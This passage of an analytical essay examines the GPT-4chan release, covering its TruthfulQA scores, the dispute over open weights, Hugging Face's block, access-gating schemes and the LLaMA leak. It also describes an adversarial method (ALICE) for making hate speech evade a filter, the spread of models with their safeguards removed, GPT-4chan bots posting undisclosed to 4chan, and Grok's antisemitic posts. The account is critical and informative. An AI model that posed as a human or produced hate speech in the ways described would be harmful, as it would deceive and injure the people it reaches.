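Kilcher offered one scientific finding in support of the project. In his video he said that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". The more measured claim in the model card was that GPT-4chan significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on a test called TruthfulQA. If the higher score showed that the model was more truthful, researchers would have had a good reason to want it.

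*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test designed to catch falsehoods that models learn by imitating people. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The larger model had learned more of what people write, including their false claims. In GPT-J's model family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

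Lin and colleagues also used GPT-3 to select questions for the test. They wrote questions that some people get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This produced 437 questions. They wrote the other 380 from that experience, without trying them on the model. GPT-3's low score was therefore partly a result of how they chose the questions.

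The test has a multiple-choice form and one in which the model writes its own answers. In the multiple-choice version that Kilcher's comparison used, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, and the model gets the point if the one true answer has the highest probability. Random guessing would score 0.226. GPT-4chan scored 0.225, and HyperAI's *Truthfulqa* leaderboard lists the largest GPT-3 at 0.21, so both models scored below chance.

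This is possible because the wrong answers are popular myths, and a model that has learned the myths prefers them to the truth. Such a model can improve simply by becoming more random. Suppose that it follows what it has learned on a share *p* of the questions, with accuracy *a*, and guesses blindly on the rest, with accuracy *c*:

expected score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

With *a* at 0.21 and *c* at 0.226, a model that never guesses scores 0.21, one that guesses half the time scores 0.218, and one that always guesses scores 0.226. As long as *a* is below *c*, any forgetting raises the score, even though the model has learned no new facts. Kurenkov thinks that fine-tuning on 4chan made GPT-J forget some common misconceptions, and that fine-tuning it on random strings of characters would probably have raised the score further. He did not run that experiment, so his explanation is plausible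 but unproven.

GPT-4chan's lead over GPT-3 was also small. The difference of 0.015 amounts to about 12 of the 817 questions, which is roughly the standard error of a single score on a test this long. Chance alone could account for much of the lead.

GPT-4chan also beat the older models on written answers, but the scoring there has a different weakness. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A true but irrelevant remark passes, and a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. They therefore also report how many answers are informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, while a human participant scored 94% and 87%. Kurenkov suspects that GPT-4chan gained points with irrelevant replies. He also doubts the automatic judge, a version of GPT-3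 that Lin and colleagues had trained to mark answers as true or false. Its marks matched those of human markers at least 90% of the time on models that were not in its training data, but that data included nothing like forum banter.

Kilcher later said that his real point was that the benchmark was weak. Kurenkov could not find an earlier statement to that effect, but Vee credits the video with making this criticism and considers it a legitimate contribution to research. The criticism is fair but not new. Lin and colleagues had already reported that most models scored below chance on the multiple-choice questions and that a model could earn full marks by not answering. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) later replaced that version of the multiple-choice test because of another flaw. A model might inflate its score by picking the odd answer out, so the paper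 recommends a version with only two choices.

### The argument over the download

Kilcher published the weights, a website where anyone could try the model, and code for running it on a server. He withheld the program that operated the bots, which he called "engineering-wise the hard part", and asked researchers who wanted the record of the bots' conversations to contact him. His model card strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked access.

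When Oakden-Rayner objected, Kilcher asked her to name one concrete harm from the model's availability that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words could not cause. He later complained that his critics were ignoring the question, but several did answer it, mostly with analogies. One compared him to a polluter who demands to be shown the lung cancer his fumes have caused. Another likened the effect of hateful text on mental health to passive smoking, which does its damage gradually. Kurenkov compared Kilcher's conduct to publishing a malware kit and pleading innocence a few days later because nobody had yet reported an attack.

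Kilcher was right to ask about existing tools, since marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. But his standard for showing added risk was too strict. A few days after a model's release, the absence of known victims is very weak evidence that it is harmless. A model can also add risk by making an existing kind of harm easier to cause, even if it makes no new kind possible. Pressed on this, Kilcher conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here.

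How much work the release saved depended on the abuser. A person who could already train language models needed only GPT-J and the /pol/ archive, both public, so the finished model saved them some time and rented computing. A person who could not program still had to find someone to build the bots. The release most helped a competent programmer who knew nothing about AI. Kurenkov points out that this person now had an explanation of the method, a trained model and the code to run it, and only had to write the code to post the model's output.

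Kilcher replied that this last part is the difficult one, because most websites require a login, which would defeat his way of posting, and even 4chan had blocked him. This is a reasonable point about beginners but less convincing about spammers, who already have accounts and posting software and lack only fresh text. The comparison with a list of swear words is weaker still, because filters easily catch repeated phrases and a language model can vary every message. Zelikman had raised this worry about GPT-2.

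Kurenkov also claimed that academics were clearly not behind the 1,400 downloads. He had no way of knowing this, because a download count does not show who downloaded the model or why. The critics also produced no case of a stranger using the model to harass anyone.

### ToxiGen and the case for Kilcher's baseline

The best evidence for Kilcher's side of the argument comes from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a project that his critics held up as a model of good conduct. The project used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless, to correct a common fault in hate-speech filters. In posts collected from the web, mentions of minorities appear so often in abuse that a filter learns to treat the mention itself as a warning sign. It then blocks harmless sentences about these groups and misses hatred that contains no slurs.

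ToxiGen prompted GPT-3 with example sentences about a group and collected the similar sentences it produced, without fine-tuning the model. More than 98% of the results contained no profanity or slurs. Human readers rated a sample of 792 statements, and for 90.5% of the machine-written ones, a majority thought a person had written them.

They also built a method called ALICE that sets a text generator against a filter. At each step it picks the next word by adding two quantities with equal weight:

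word score = 0.5 × log P(word under GPT-3) + 0.5 × log P(wrong verdict by the filter)

When the prompt is toxic, the method favours words that read naturally and make the filter more likely to misclassify the text as harmless. In a comparison of 250 statements, HateBERT, a widely used filter, misclassified 26.4% of those written with ALICE and 16.8% of those written without it. Some of that success came from milder text. On a five-point scale of harm, readers gave statements that began from toxic prompts an average of 2.97 when they were written with ALICE and 3.75 when they were not.

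The gain for defenders was large. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested the filter HateBERT on three collections of human-written text, before and after training it on ToxiGen. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a random toxic statement above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test collection | HateBERT before | HateBERT after |
| --- | --- | --- |
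| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 |

A second filter, based on a model called RoBERTa, improved on all three collections too, though mostly by less.

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledged that bad actors could use their methods to spread machine-written hate, but argued that ignoring the possibility would not make it go away. Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen*, a blog post on the project, concluded that the methods offer "far greater value in helping to combat such language". Kurenkov contrasts this weighing of harms and benefits with Kilcher's silence on the subject. The contrast is fair, although Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the benefit carefully and did not estimate the misuse.

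ToxiGen released its statements, example sentences, code and two improved filters, but no model trained to write hate speech. Anyone who wanted to generate more statements with GPT-3 needed an OpenAI account, which OpenAI could close. Kurenkov wrote in 2022 that users had to fill in a form stating their intentions before they could get the data. The project's current page, Microsoft's *ToxiGen*, describes the form as "Optional, but helpful" and says it is for tracking how people use the data. Downloading the data requires a free Hugging Face account. The page says the material is for research only, but nobody checks this or refuses anyone access.

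A few examples were enough to make GPT-3 write convincing hate speech, and Hartvigsen and colleagues expected their method to work with any generator that writes like a human. GPT-J was weaker than GPT-3, but anyone could download it and nobody could switch it off. In June 2022, an abuser could probably have got much of what GPT-4chan offered by showing GPT-J a few posts from /pol/, without any training.

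The marginal risk of Kilcher's release was therefore probably small, as he said, but the marginal benefit of making the model public was even smaller. A public download mainly added people who would not have wanted to explain why they wanted the model. Detection researchers could have requested it from him and used it just as well, and his scoring method needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which a hosted service can supply. Anyone who wanted to check the TruthfulQA result could also have requested the model or used a hosted service.

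### The statement of June 2022

On 21 June two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political philosopher Rob Reich, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". It called the deployment "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and said Kilcher's actions "deserve censure". It condemned him for deceptively posting over 30,000 messages imitating hateful comments without identifying the author as a bot. It also noted that people had linked /pol/ to white-supremacist violence, including the mass shooting in Buffalo the month before.

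By 5 July the statement had 360 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and senior staff of Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. Papasavva and Zannettou signed, although Kilcher had trained the model on the archive they had published. Kurenkov also signed, as did Hamid Palangi, who had worked on ToxiGen.

This was not contradictory, because the statement did not condemn training on toxic text. It allowed that there could be a reasonable case for doing so, such as to detect and understand toxicity on the internet or for general analysis. Liang repeated the point when he announced the statement on Twitter. Some readers missed the distinction. AI Business, in *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, reported that the signatories were condemning the creation of the model, and Vee described the statement as a censure of its release.

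The statement barely covered release. It mentioned that Kilcher had called the release a prank, but included no argument that he should have withheld the weights and no proposal for who should have received them. That omission may help explain why so many people signed. Employees of Meta and OpenAI could agree that nobody should secretly flood a forum with racist posts. They would have had trouble agreeing on who should get a model, because Meta had recently embraced fairly open release and OpenAI offered the public only an API.

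Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but refused to support the letter condemning it. He posted that a condemnation letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as Analytics India Magazine reported in *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, and he thought there must be more civil and practical approaches. Vee raised a related objection. A few hundred researchers with good credentials were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who used free tools at home, and she doubted that the two groups formed one community with shared rules. She also asked how far responsibility extended, since Kilcher had relied on the people who collected the 4chan posts, the makers of the base model and the site that hosted GPT-4chan.

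Tran's objection has some merit. The statement admitted that the field lacked norms for developing and deploying models responsibly, but singled out one person without proposing any. However, the conduct it described broke a much older rule against deceiving people in experiments, which applied whether or not the AI field had agreed on its own norms. No employer or ethics board could hold Kilcher to account for the project, so public criticism was one of the few sanctions left. He told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for deciding to start the project at all.

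### Who should have had access

Kurenkov accepted that GPT-4chan could be useful to researchers but argued that they should have had to request it. Kilcher could have invited them to email him, as he did with the record of the bots' conversations. Rowan Zellers had shared the largest version of Grover on request in 2019, and users must agree to terms before downloading ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Kilcher had asked Hugging Face about a controlled release, but the site's tool for this was not ready. He could still have waited or handled the requests himself.

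The proposal would take few resources, but it depends entirely on the judgement of the person reading the emails. Kilcher would have decided who counted as a researcher, though he had a large audience of fans and no training in making such decisions. A fair process would also have to admit independent researchers like him, who cannot prove their good faith with a university address.

Liang and colleagues had published a more detailed answer on 17 May, less than three weeks before Kilcher's video. Their call for community norms divides a release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. They describe three groups who could receive access: colleagues the developer knows and trusts, outsiders who apply and are approved, and the general public. A developer would extend access from one group to the next only after meeting set conditions, such as passing a safety test or allowing enough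 time for analysis.

Their proposed review board would work in the middle ring. A developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most urgent. A researcher submits a two- or three-page proposal that sets out the aim, the kind of access needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics plan, and they can negotiate a different form of access. The board then recommends approval, rejection or delay. The developer makes the final decision, but the wider community can see if it overrules the board. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge from these decisions over time, much as they do from court cases.

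They wanted the board to include universities, companies and civil society, and warned that the public would not trust a board that developers dominated. They also noted that researchers can work with a model's weights on computers that the developer controls. This arrangement would have suited GPT-4chan, because a detection researcher could have studied the model in detail without downloading it.

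Yet the board would not have stopped Kilcher. Joining was voluntary, and the board was meant to help developers choose among applicants, whereas he wanted to give his model to everybody. The call was also about research access and explicitly excluded the deployment of models to the public, so it did not cover the bots either. A board also could not have denied him what he needed to build the model. Liang and colleagues distinguish a finished model from the "indirect assets" used to build one, such as code and training data, and in this case those were already public, along with the base model.

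Nobody seems to have set the board up, and Solaiman still found no standards body a year later.

Oakden-Rayner wanted access to GPT-4chan, and to any later model that could do harm, to be controlled much as it is for medical data. Medical researchers routinely share records that could harm patients if they leaked. To use the collections of scans and hospital records she mentioned, an applicant registers, describes the planned research and signs an agreement on how to use the data. One of these collections, the hospital database MIMIC, also requires a course in research ethics.

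The comparison is imperfect because a medical agreement protects the people whose records are in the collection, whereas a hateful model endangers strangers. Signed agreements also work best on people with a career to lose, and they don't bind an anonymous troll who gets a copy from someone else. Her condition is also very broad, since almost any language model could do some harm, and reviewing them all would take a lot of work. Still, an application process would have put off casual abusers and left a record of who had received the model.

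Oakden-Rayner also thought that Hugging Face, which she called the model's "custodian", should run the system. She argued that the company should review the ethics of the models it hosts and put the harmful ones behind approval or a usage agreement, whatever their makers prefer. Kurenkov instead relied on the developer's judgement, and the Stanford board on the developer's consent, both of which are of little use when the developer wants no restrictions.

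## How Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan after it had been copied

Hugging Face first hosted GPT-4chan with a warning. Within days of the model's release in June 2022, it blocked all downloads, and it then made the block indefinite. Staff explained these decisions on the model's discussion pages, where users also told one another where to find copies.

### From a warning to an indefinite block

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. A staff member confirmed this in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion Kilcher opened to ask how he could get the model restored, and added that the company should have asked him to delay until it understood the trade-offs better. The weeks before the release were Hugging Face's best chance to control who got the model, because the weights were not yet public. Kilcher might well have agreed to wait, since he later told the company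 that he would accept any warnings, registration or other conditions it wanted, and that he would not mind if it refused to host the model.

Hugging Face at first decided to leave the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained why in *Decision to Post*, the discussion Cramer had opened. He said the company did not support the experiment with the bots and would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But it thought researchers could learn from testing a model trained on such data, and from looking more closely at forums like 4chan, whose text was sometimes already in the training data of large models. He also cited the TruthfulQA score. The company set two conditions for keeping the model up, and both were met. The model card and the video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the company had to disable the widget, a box on the page where visitors could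 type a prompt and read the model's reply.

Disabling the widget did little to prevent abuse. One user pointed out that the main danger was that somebody with the weights could automatically generate far more replies than a visitor could get one at a time from the widget, as Kilcher had just shown. Hugging Face ran the widget on its own computers and could have limited or stopped its use at any time, but it couldn't control how people used the weights, which it had left available to download.

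Delangue said the company was already working on a gate. Several users asked why the model should stay available in the meantime. One accepted that it might seem unfair to restrict a few models before the tool was ready for all of them, but thought open access was the greater risk. Another noted that people had already downloaded GPT-4chan more than a thousand times, and urged the company to remove the weights before anyone used them to automate harassment. Hugging Face then rushed to release the gate and applied it to the model. Soon afterwards, a user who had clicked through the gate got an error message and asked whether the error was intentional. Another user replied with directions to a copy on a different site.

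Hugging Face went on to block every download, as Delangue confirmed to Vice in *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). A staff member told users that the company had three priorities, which were open and reproducible research, limiting the spread of racist, sexist and similar content that directly hurts people, and working with the developer and the community. Hugging Face had first tried to work with them to change the model's page, but it thought it had to act quickly and ran out of time. It then weighed research against harm and judged that the concerns about harm were clearly greater.

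Kilcher objected more to the wording of the restrictions than to having them. He worried that a ban on all experiments with people would rule out good experiments, and he did not want the definition of misuse to depend on other websites' terms of service. The notice on the disabled page had this second weakness. It defined misuse as deliberately generating harmful content "on all websites where bots are prohibited", so harassment on a site that permits bots would seem to fall outside that definition.

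Finally, Hugging Face announced that it would keep the model blocked indefinitely. It understood why researchers wanted to examine the model, but it had found no licence or access gate that would ensure people used it only for research.

No gated download could meet that standard, because an approved researcher can pass the file on. If Hugging Face applied the same standard to every model, it could host very few. The decision is easier to defend as a judgement that GPT-4chan offered too little benefit to justify the risk. In giving its reasons, Hugging Face also didn't mention hosted access for approved researchers, although it already had the technology, since the widget worked in much the same way.

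### Copies beyond the company's reach

Nobody knows how many people made the 1,400-odd downloads before the block. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) explains that Hugging Face publishes download counts for each model page, not each user, and that someone who switches to a new machine may download the same model again. But one person is enough to repost a file, and according to Kurenkov, several people did, sharing the links on Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's own chat server.

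One user said he had copied the model because he thought people should be allowed to have it. Another said that many researchers were asking him to run evaluations, and suggested that Kilcher post the weights elsewhere while Hugging Face decided what to do. Because of the block, people with a legitimate purpose therefore also turned to the unofficial copies.

Staff then had to decide how much the model's page could reveal about these copies. Kilcher asked whether he could link to another download source, and staff said no because that would defeat the purpose of the restriction. He then raised two harder cases. The page linked to the project's website, which might explain how to get the model, and it listed checksums, which are short codes for verifying that a copied file is intact. The company let him keep the link but told him to remove the checksums. That decision is hard to defend, since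 a link to instructions is more useful to a stranger than a code for checking a file they haven't found yet. Hugging Face could enforce rules only on its own pages, not on Kilcher's website.

The block also gave some people a reason to make more copies. In a later comment, Cynthia Systems, a Californian company, announced that it would keep backups of models that hosts might consider inappropriate. It argued that a dominant platform should not decide what researchers can use, and said it was exploring GPT-4chan as a basis for a hate-speech detector.

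Even so, the block made the model less convenient to get. Programmers commonly load a model by putting its Hugging Face name in their code, which no longer worked for GPT-4chan. Viewers who followed the video to the model's page found a notice instead of a download. This probably put off many casual users, though nobody measured how many. The company also stopped supporting the model with its storage and reputation, and it set a public precedent for refusing to host a model. Staff encouraged Kilcher to leave the page up without the weights so that people could still read and continue the discussion.

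Hugging Face's block could not affect anyone who already had the file. It also partly hindered the wrong people, because a university researcher may hesitate to use an unofficial copy of a banned model, while a troll would not.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, ran into the same problem by announcing its restrictions in advance. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it said it would ban models of real people, which had been used to make pornography without consent. It promised uploaders a short period before removal. Users organised an archive and moved the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on 4chan, found that a single archive of models removed from other hosts supplied 98.7% of the sexual models that users linked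 to. The study concludes that hosts should focus on preventing harmful models from being published, because deleting them afterwards is too late.

### Grok in July 2025

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can correct it for everyone at once. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to do this in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X, sometimes without provocation, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

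xAI later published an account of the failure, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model brought back a set of outdated instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. When a discussion already contained hate speech, Grok therefore added more of it. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and tested the instructions to find the ones responsible. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m.

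On the same day, xAI said it was deleting the offensive posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It then removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new instructions. After Grok returned, some users demanded MechaHitler back, but they couldn't restore it themselves because they had never had a copy of the system. By contrast, anyone who had downloaded GPT-4chan could keep running it unchanged.

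Central control did not prevent the harm, and it let one faulty update affect every conversation on X at once. The failure was unusually easy to notice because Grok was posting in public under its own name. A user who generates abuse through a private account is harder to spot. xAI also had a strong commercial reason to act, which a company that profited from offensive output might lack.

### Hugging Face's rules since 2022

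During the dispute, Delangue admitted that his company was "just scratching the surface" of ethical review. Hugging Face updated its content policy a year later. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, both for what users see on the site and for how models represent people. The company also said it preferred to let users and developers settle disputes between themselves and would step in only when necessary.

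Hugging Face's current content policy dates from 10 April 2025 and had not changed by late October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The company can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend the uploader's account. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terrorist material. The list of restricted content, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, also includes content that promotes discrimination or hate speech.

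It is unclear how the hate-speech rule applies to a model, because a file of weights promotes nothing until somebody runs it. The duty to consider in advance what a model could generate covers only child abuse and terrorism. Hugging Face could probably still block a new GPT-4chan, because its policy allows it to moderate other types of content as machine learning develops. But the decision would be at the company's discretion, much as it was in 2022.

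The gate that the company rushed out for GPT-4chan is now a standard feature, and whoever uploads a model decides whether to use it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that models are ungated by default. If the uploader turns the gate on, the site automatically admits anyone who shares their contact details, unless the uploader opts to approve each request by hand. The uploader can also withdraw a user's access later, but this only stops further downloads. The gate is useful to a careful developer, but because the uploader controls it, it is not the independent check that Oakden-Rayner wanted.

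Hugging Face users can report a model that they think breaks the rules. According to the company's *Moderation* page, a report opens a public discussion. This makes the company's decisions easier to scrutinise, but readers can also use the discussion to find a dangerous model. In practice, the site reviews models mainly after complaints. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models in cybercrime, found that the site did not proactively restrict models without safeguards.

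A company may also fail to control a tool that it hosts on its own computers. Hugging Face's "Spaces" let outside developers run AI tools that visitors use in a web browser. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs that 3% checked their output. None checked what users typed or uploaded. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a woman in a photograph when asked. Senator Margaret Hassan cited these findings in a letter to Delangue that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. She asked him to explain the company's reported position that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

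Hugging Face has a harder job than xAI, which controlled a single chatbot, because it runs thousands of tools built by other people. But it can still switch off a Space, which stops the tool from working for everyone who relied on that page.

### Thousands of models without safeguards

Many people who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model share the result. Most of these altered models are general-purpose models that no longer refuse requests, so a user can often get hate speech, help with fraud or malicious code by asking. GPT-4chan was unusual because it produced hateful text without being asked.

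Estimates of their number depend on what researchers count. Lin, Li and colleagues found 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, but their definition covers any model without effective safeguards. It includes even the unmodified GPT-J, the model Kilcher started from. Sokhansanj found 8,608 model pages by searching names and descriptions for telling words, including "roleplay", which also describes many harmless models.

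10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a narrower count, covering only models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and March 2026, users published 3,471 such models and 8,164 repackaged copies, many of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. These figures are also approximate, because an AI model sorted the models and no person checked its accuracy. Still, the number has clearly grown. The site listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

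Lin, Li and colleagues also tested whether such models behave as their labels suggest. They sent 55 harmful requests, five from each of 11 categories, to 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them. A program counted a request as answered if the reply contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases.

| Type of request | Answered by models without safeguards | Answered by models with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
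| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Malicious software | 89% | 30% |
| All 11 categories | 69% | 23% |

The method would count a rambling, useless reply as an answer, so the researchers also used two AI judges to rate the replies' harmfulness from 1 to 5. On hate, insults and violence, one judge's ratings averaged 4.47 for the models without safeguards and 1.99 for the others. Five requests are a small sample for such a broad category, but the gap is large. The models without safeguards still refused nearly half of these requests. Evidently, either removing a model's refusals works less well for some subjects than for others, or some of the models had kept part of their training.

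Sokhansanj found a larger difference with other requests, such as those about election disinformation and instructions for crimes. Twenty altered models complied with 80.0% of them on average, and unmodified models with 19.2%. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times their size, so an abuser does not need expensive hardware to avoid refusals.

Removing these altered models from Hugging Face would be harder than removing GPT-4chan was. 10a Labs calculates that users repackage each one 2.4 times on average and publish the copies from separate accounts, so deleting the original has little effect on the supply. Lin, Li and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to five other hosting platforms.

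Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions, so a host could reduce the supply more by acting against a few busy accounts than by pursuing the thousand or so people who alter models. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of that account's models remain in circulation.

Commercial hosting services seem to offer few uncensored models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj looked through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and found one among 529. Someone who wants an uncensored model therefore usually has to download and run it, which still excludes people without the skill or a suitable computer, though that barrier is falling. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to require a senior specialist but can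 now be done with a $400 laptop.

Not everyone who downloads an altered model intends harm. Schwartz mentioned security research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and a counterterrorism researcher told NPR that police could use such models to simulate attacks. When 10a Labs examined 1,643 published programs built on altered models, it classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Banning all altered models would stop some useful work, but banning only malicious ones would require the host to judge each developer's purpose.

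Hugging Face has acted in individual cases. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the company had removed one model that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but that many other models altered to remove their safeguards were still on the site. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 of these altered models. Stokel-Walker questioned whether the company was following its own content policy, and thought the issue more pressing now that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying it. The developer of one popular program for removing safeguards is preparing for stricter rules, and told NPR that he was working to keep it publicly available even if hosts such as Hugging Face take the altered models down.

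## OPT, LLaMA and BLOOM in 2022 and 2023: access by application and by licence

Hugging Face decided in June 2022 that no licence or access gate could reserve GPT-4chan for researchers. Other developers were already trying both methods. On 3 May, Meta had offered the weights of its large language model OPT-175B to researchers whose applications it approved. BigScience, a research collaboration of about 1,000 people, was preparing to let anyone download its model BLOOM under a licence that forbade certain uses. Both approaches gave users the model files.

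### Applying for OPT-175B

Meta's OPT-175B had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and did roughly as well on most standard tests. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), who built it, argued in *OPT* that researchers could not properly study such models through a paid API. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but people had to apply for the largest. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta opened applications to academic researchers; people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations; and industrial research laboratories.

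The team had some reason for caution, because OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM when given 10,000 opening lines to continue. The team suspected that unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data had made the model better at both writing and recognising abuse. In one test of detecting racist and sexist statements, OPT-175B scored 0.81 and GPT-3 0.67 on a measure that penalises both missed abuse and false alarms. The team added no safeguards because it was trying to replicate GPT-3. It considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted researchers to measure its limitations first.

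In July, Meta (2022) reported that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model. It had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. Staff checked every form by hand before sending a download link. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an institutional email address and described their research in detail, so an independent researcher with no publications would have been a low priority. The figures do not show how many applicants Meta turned down, because it was still expanding access gradually.

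Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), which recipients accepted by clicking "I Accept", allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses. Permission ended automatically if a recipient broke the terms, and Meta could withdraw it at any time. But the agreement did not require recipients to store the weights securely, and its rules on sharing were unclear. Recipients could distribute copies for their own non-commercial research, with the licence attached, but could not sublicense the model. The agreement also did not mention hate speech, so using the model to write it was a breach only if the result was illegal or violated somebody's rights.

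### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* announced a new model, available on nearly the same conditions. The same groups could apply, and Meta decided case by case. The *LLaMA License Agreement* repeated most of the earlier terms and added stricter export rules. People in comprehensively sanctioned countries could not download the model, and recipients promised not to disguise their location.

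LLaMA was more tempting to share than OPT-175B. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that it came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Running OPT-175B took 16 data-centre processors, whereas 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines.

A week after the announcement, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole model on 4chan. Other people put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face. CyberScoop reported that somebody had proposed adding the download link to Meta's own GitHub repository.

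Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes GitHub's notice to one user about Meta's complaint of copyright infringement or unauthorised use. That user's page went offline, and Delangue of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. The requests could not remove the BitTorrent copies. Meta acknowledged to Vice that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

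Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican), who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had assessed the risk of a leak beforehand, and what it had done to trace copies and misuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API, and whether it had a policy for deciding that a model should not be public.

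The letter's evidence of harm was weak. LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, but a fraudster can easily write such a note without help. People had also used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder. The senators' criticism of Meta's preparation was more convincing. They pointed out that LLaMA's documentation appeared not to consider what would happen if the public got the model, although a leak was easy to foresee.

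VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, and that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for use by businesses as well as researchers. Even without the leak, the application requirement would have kept models of this kind from the general public for less than five months.

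### The arithmetic of a gated download

A single recipient who shares the file defeats the gate for everyone, because people who were refused can then use that copy. Suppose that *n* people receive a model and that each has the same independent chance *p* of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is one minus the chance that nobody leaks:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance that nobody does is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of a leak is about 99%. With 139 recipients, a leak is more likely than not. With 668, the number of entities Meta had approved for OPT-175B by July 2022, the chance is about 96%.

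To reduce the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients to 10% through better vetting alone, the developer would have to find people whose individual risk was about 1 in 9,500, nearly fifty times lower than in the example. Cutting the number of recipients to 20 would have about the same effect with the same vetting, but it would exclude nearly all the researchers the release was meant to help.

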